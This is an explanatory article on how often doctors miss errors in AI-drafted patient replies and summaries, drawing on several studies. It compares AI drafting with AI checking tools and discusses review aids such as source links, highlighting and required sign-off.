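In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed four faulty drafts of replies to patients. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and on average a doctor missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts. Only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors (seven to nine) sent the faulty drafts without any edits.

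If at least 13 doctors missed an error and no more than nine sent the draft unedited, at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that used edits as a sign of careful review would have counted these doctors as careful.

The doctors did not realize that they had reviewed the drafts poorly. Fifteen of the 20 considered the drafts safe to use, although 19 had just sent at least one that contained an error.

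With only 20 doctors, the exact rates are uncertain. If 13 miss an error, the true share could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. All 20 worked from drafts, so it's also unclear how many would have missed the blood clot or the diabetes when writing their own replies. They may have read less carefully than usual because no real patient was at risk. But errors were unusually common, at four in 18 drafts, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.

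### Why a good draft is hard to check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own judgment and to overlook evidence against it. It is a particular problem with machines that are usually right. If one draft in 20 contains a harmful error, a doctor who sends every draft unread will avoid harmful errors 95% of the time and may never hear about the other 5%. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors in their study became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Fluent writing makes the problem worse, because a faulty draft reads as well as a good one.

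Checking a draft is also a different task from writing a reply. A doctor writing from scratch has to ask what might be wrong with the child, but one who is given a draft about stomach viruses may ask only whether its advice is sensible for a child who has one, which it is. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged that draft. To catch the error, they had to go back to the parent's message and make the diagnosis themselves, even though the draft seemed to have done that already.

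An older study, *The effect of using a large language model to respond* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), found that drafts can also influence what doctors recommend. Six radiation oncologists answered messages from fictional cancer patients, first without help and then by editing GPT-4 drafts. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169, and the edited drafts 160.

The edited replies were also closer in content to the drafts than to the doctors' own replies. The drafts contained more education and self-care advice but were less likely to tell patients to come in for an examination. Agreement between doctors on the content of a reply rose from 0.10 to 0.52 when they edited drafts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. More consistent care could be an improvement, but two doctors who keep most of the same draft will agree even if it is wrong.

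In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), the oncologists judged that the GPT-4 draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was. Two doctors assessed 56 of the 100 drafts, so these percentages are shares of assessments, not of drafts. The drafts came from a 2023 model, and newer ones probably do better.

### From 1,000 drafts to 20 patients

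Suppose a clinic's software drafts 1,000 replies, 50 of them contain a harmful error, and doctors miss 40% of those errors. Then 50 × 0.4 = 20 harmful replies reach patients. The table shows how this result changes with each number. Only the two-thirds figure comes from a study.

| Scenario | Drafts | Drafts with a harmful error | Errors missed | Harmful replies sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 50 | 40% | 20 |
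| Doctors miss two thirds, as in the simulation | 1,000 | 50 | 67% | 33 |
| A better model makes half as many errors | 1,000 | 25 | 40% | 10 |
| The model is better, but doctors check less carefully | 1,000 | 25 | 80% | 20 |
| The clinic uses twice as many drafts | 2,000 | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| A second doctor also checks every draft | 1,000 | 50 | 16% | 8 |

Halving the error rate or the miss rate halves the number of harmful replies. But the two rates can affect each other. In the fourth row, doctors trust the better model more and miss twice the share of its errors, which cancels the improvement.

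The last row assumes that the two doctors' misses are unrelated (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). In practice, both would probably miss the same difficult errors, such as the child's diabetes, and the result would be between 8 and 20.

Better checking also takes time. If one extra minute per draft cut the miss rate from 40% to 20%, the clinic would spend nearly 17 more hours on review to prevent ten harmful replies, or 100 minutes for each one. Spending 100 minutes to catch a blood clot is reasonable, but the clinic probably bought the software to save time.

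In practice, doctors discard many drafts, which limits the harm. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in live pilots used few drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used. *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*, from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, reports that Dartmouth researchers analyzed 146,000 portal messages and found that editing a draft can take longer than writing a reply from scratch.

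Better models may change that. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from the system built into Epic, a widely used hospital record system, averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality. Drafts from the hospital's own set-ups, which used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians expected them to need less editing. The study did not establish whether the drafts were safe. Doctors may also read drafts less carefully if they rarely need to change them.

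### Errors that survive the doctor's signature

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, preprint, October 2026) reports a trial in a children's emergency department that measured which errors clinicians catch in real documents. The final analysis covered 117 discharges, 58 of them with papers drafted by a language model. Clinicians removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded incorrectly.

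The difference is too large to be due to chance. One likely reason is that the clinicians had just treated the child and would notice a mention of a test that never took place. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to spot. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulfate. Once the model has written out one of these, the reader can no longer see that the abbreviation was ambiguous.

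No final record, with or without AI, contained a discrepancy that the researchers considered seriously consequential. But with 58 AI-drafted records, the true rate of such discrepancies could still be as high as about 5% (at that rate, the chance of finding none in 58 records is 0.95⁵⁸, or about 0.05).

The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but most of the wrong abbreviations remained. The amount of editing was also a poor measure of accuracy in a pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that trainee doctors edited a smaller share of AI-written hospital summaries than of physician-written ones, but senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones.

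Grolleau's pilot of AI-written hospital summaries was more favorable and concluded that such systems could enter clinical care with "minimal safety risk", according to epocrates (2026). But its safety outcomes came from physicians' own reports, which leave out any errors the physicians didn't notice.

### A summary tool in seven hospitals

Bodanki and colleagues released a preprint in August 2026 on an Epic summary tool built into the record system of a seven-hospital network. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that 97.8% of surveyed clinicians found the tool easy to use, but that an automated detector flagged 11.79% of its statements as hallucinations.

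The detector checked 40,452 statements in 671 summaries, or about 60 per summary, so it flagged an average of seven in each.

The rate depends on a detector that the researchers validated on only five summaries, where it disagreed with physicians on about nine of 295 statements. If it is wrong equally often elsewhere, the true hallucination rate could be anywhere from 9% (if all its mistakes are false alarms) to 15% (if all are missed hallucinations). The rate also doesn't measure how many of the hallucinations could have harmed a patient.

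The tool used an average of only 5.8% of a patient's notes. This is not necessarily a fault, although Yesil Science criticizes the tool for ignoring the rest. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes Inpatient Insights, apparently the same tool, as highlighting important updates in recent data, which would mean skipping most old notes. Inconsistency between versions is a greater problem for reviewers. Only 37.9% of 385 regenerated summaries had the same meaning as the first version, so a doctor who had carefully checked one version could not assume that the next was right.

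Checking 60 statements at ten seconds each would take ten minutes per patient, or two and a half hours for a doctor with 15 patients. Few doctors would have that much time. Still, 45.9% of the clinicians felt comfortable relying on the tool with little checking.

### When the AI system checks the clinician

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, reversed the roles. Its clinicians, mostly clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship, make their own decisions and type them into the record. A tool called AI Consult then looks for mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works:

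1. The clinician fills in a field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, and moves on to another.
2. GPT-4o reads the record so far, along with local guidelines, and returns a color, a reason and a suggested action.
3. Green means no concerns. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.
4. The clinician can change the decision or keep it.

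The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. For the other half, the software recorded its warnings but didn't show them. Independent physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from.

In the main period of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Calculated from the published results, about 29% of visits with the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with 35% without it, and about 49% had a treatment error, compared with 57%. The median visit was longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0.

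The warnings alone had much less effect. In the first month, the reductions were 6% for diagnosis and 4% for treatment, and both could have been due to chance. Clinicians who saw the red warnings left about as many problems unresolved as those who could not see them. Penda then made the software faster, coached the clinicians and showed each one how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning dropped to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

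Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The physicians judged visits by the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. They also agreed only modestly on what was an error (0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool's help were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

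A later randomized trial at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes more rigorously. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of cases with the AI tool and 2.0% without it, according to ReachMD, even though documentation and treatment planning were better with the tool.

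This result doesn't rule out a benefit. If the two groups were the same size, the figures are compatible with anything from about four fewer failures per 1,000 patients to eight more, and the true range is wider because each clinician treated many patients. Detecting a drop from 2.0% to 1.7% would take roughly 30,000 patients in each group. Most primary care patients get better whatever the clinician does, so even a real reduction in errors may have little effect on the average patient within two weeks.

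An AI checker can also introduce errors. The 2025 study by Korom and colleagues found no safety report in which the checker's advice had actively caused harm. But Agweyu and colleagues separately evaluated a language model that advised clinicians on their notes and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%). Sixty-seven such recommendations ended up in the final notes. The clinicians also fully removed an existing risk from their notes in 118 encounters (8.0%). The evaluation did not show whether the advice prevented more harm than it added.

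Even so, an AI checker has an advantage over AI drafting because the clinician commits to a judgment before seeing the model's, so automation bias has less influence. A clinician who ignores a correct warning also leaves the patient no worse off than without the tool, whereas a doctor who overlooks an error in a draft sends the patient the software's mistake. But an AI checker doesn't save the clinician any writing. In the NOHARM study, physicians often left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4, so a checker's good advice can also go unused.

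### Links, highlights and sign-off

Three common proposals for improving review are to link each statement to its source, highlight doubtful claims, and make the doctor confirm that they have checked the text.

Links speed up checking by taking the doctor straight to the relevant note. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* tested summaries for patients with heart failure that linked key details to the original documents. Physicians who relied on these summaries often reviewed records faster, with no loss of accuracy. The pilot tested the summaries as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the links contributed or whether they helped physicians catch errors. A link would have led the reader back to the original abbreviation in the emergency department's papers, but it can't point to something the text leaves out. For example, the reply about stomach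 viruses could have linked to an excellent page on the subject without revealing what the reply omitted.

Highlighting directs the doctor's limited attention to the riskiest statements. A system like VeriFact could supply the highlights by marking claims it can't find in the record. Penda's colored warnings, a related method, have been through a large test, but they marked problems in the clinician's work rather than in an AI draft.

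Highlighting risks making the remaining text look safe. Without highlights, doctors in the earlier hypothetical missed 20 of 50 errors. Suppose with highlights they miss only 10% of highlighted errors but 60% of the others, because they read the remaining text less carefully.

- If the software highlights 35 of the 50 errors, doctors miss 3.5 highlighted errors and 9 others, for a total of 12.5.
- If it highlights only 15, they miss 1.5 highlighted errors and 21 others, for a total of 22.5, which is worse than no highlights at all.

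The second case is realistic for omissions, since even the purpose-built methods that Fox and colleagues tested missed most of them. A hospital should therefore count both the errors doctors catch in the highlights and the errors they miss in the unmarked text.

Required sign-off is the easiest option to introduce, and Ontario's procurement agency is considering it for AI scribes. It makes clear who is responsible, but the evidence that it improves checking is weak. The doctors in the simulation had to decide to send each message, and most still sent the errors. Penda's clinicians had to acknowledge red warnings, but this made little difference until the coaching and the technical fixes. A general confirmation such as "I have reviewed this text" would probably do even less, because it doesn't point the doctor to a particular problem.

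A more demanding version would have the doctor record a decision before seeing the draft, such as whether the patient needs care today, this week or not at all. This might not be enough by itself, since the oncologists had also answered the messages before editing the drafts, and their edits still stayed close to GPT-4's text. But with the decision recorded, the software could hold back any draft that was less urgent than the doctor's decision. A doctor who had chosen "today" for the child with diabetes would get a warning before sending the advice about stomach viruses.
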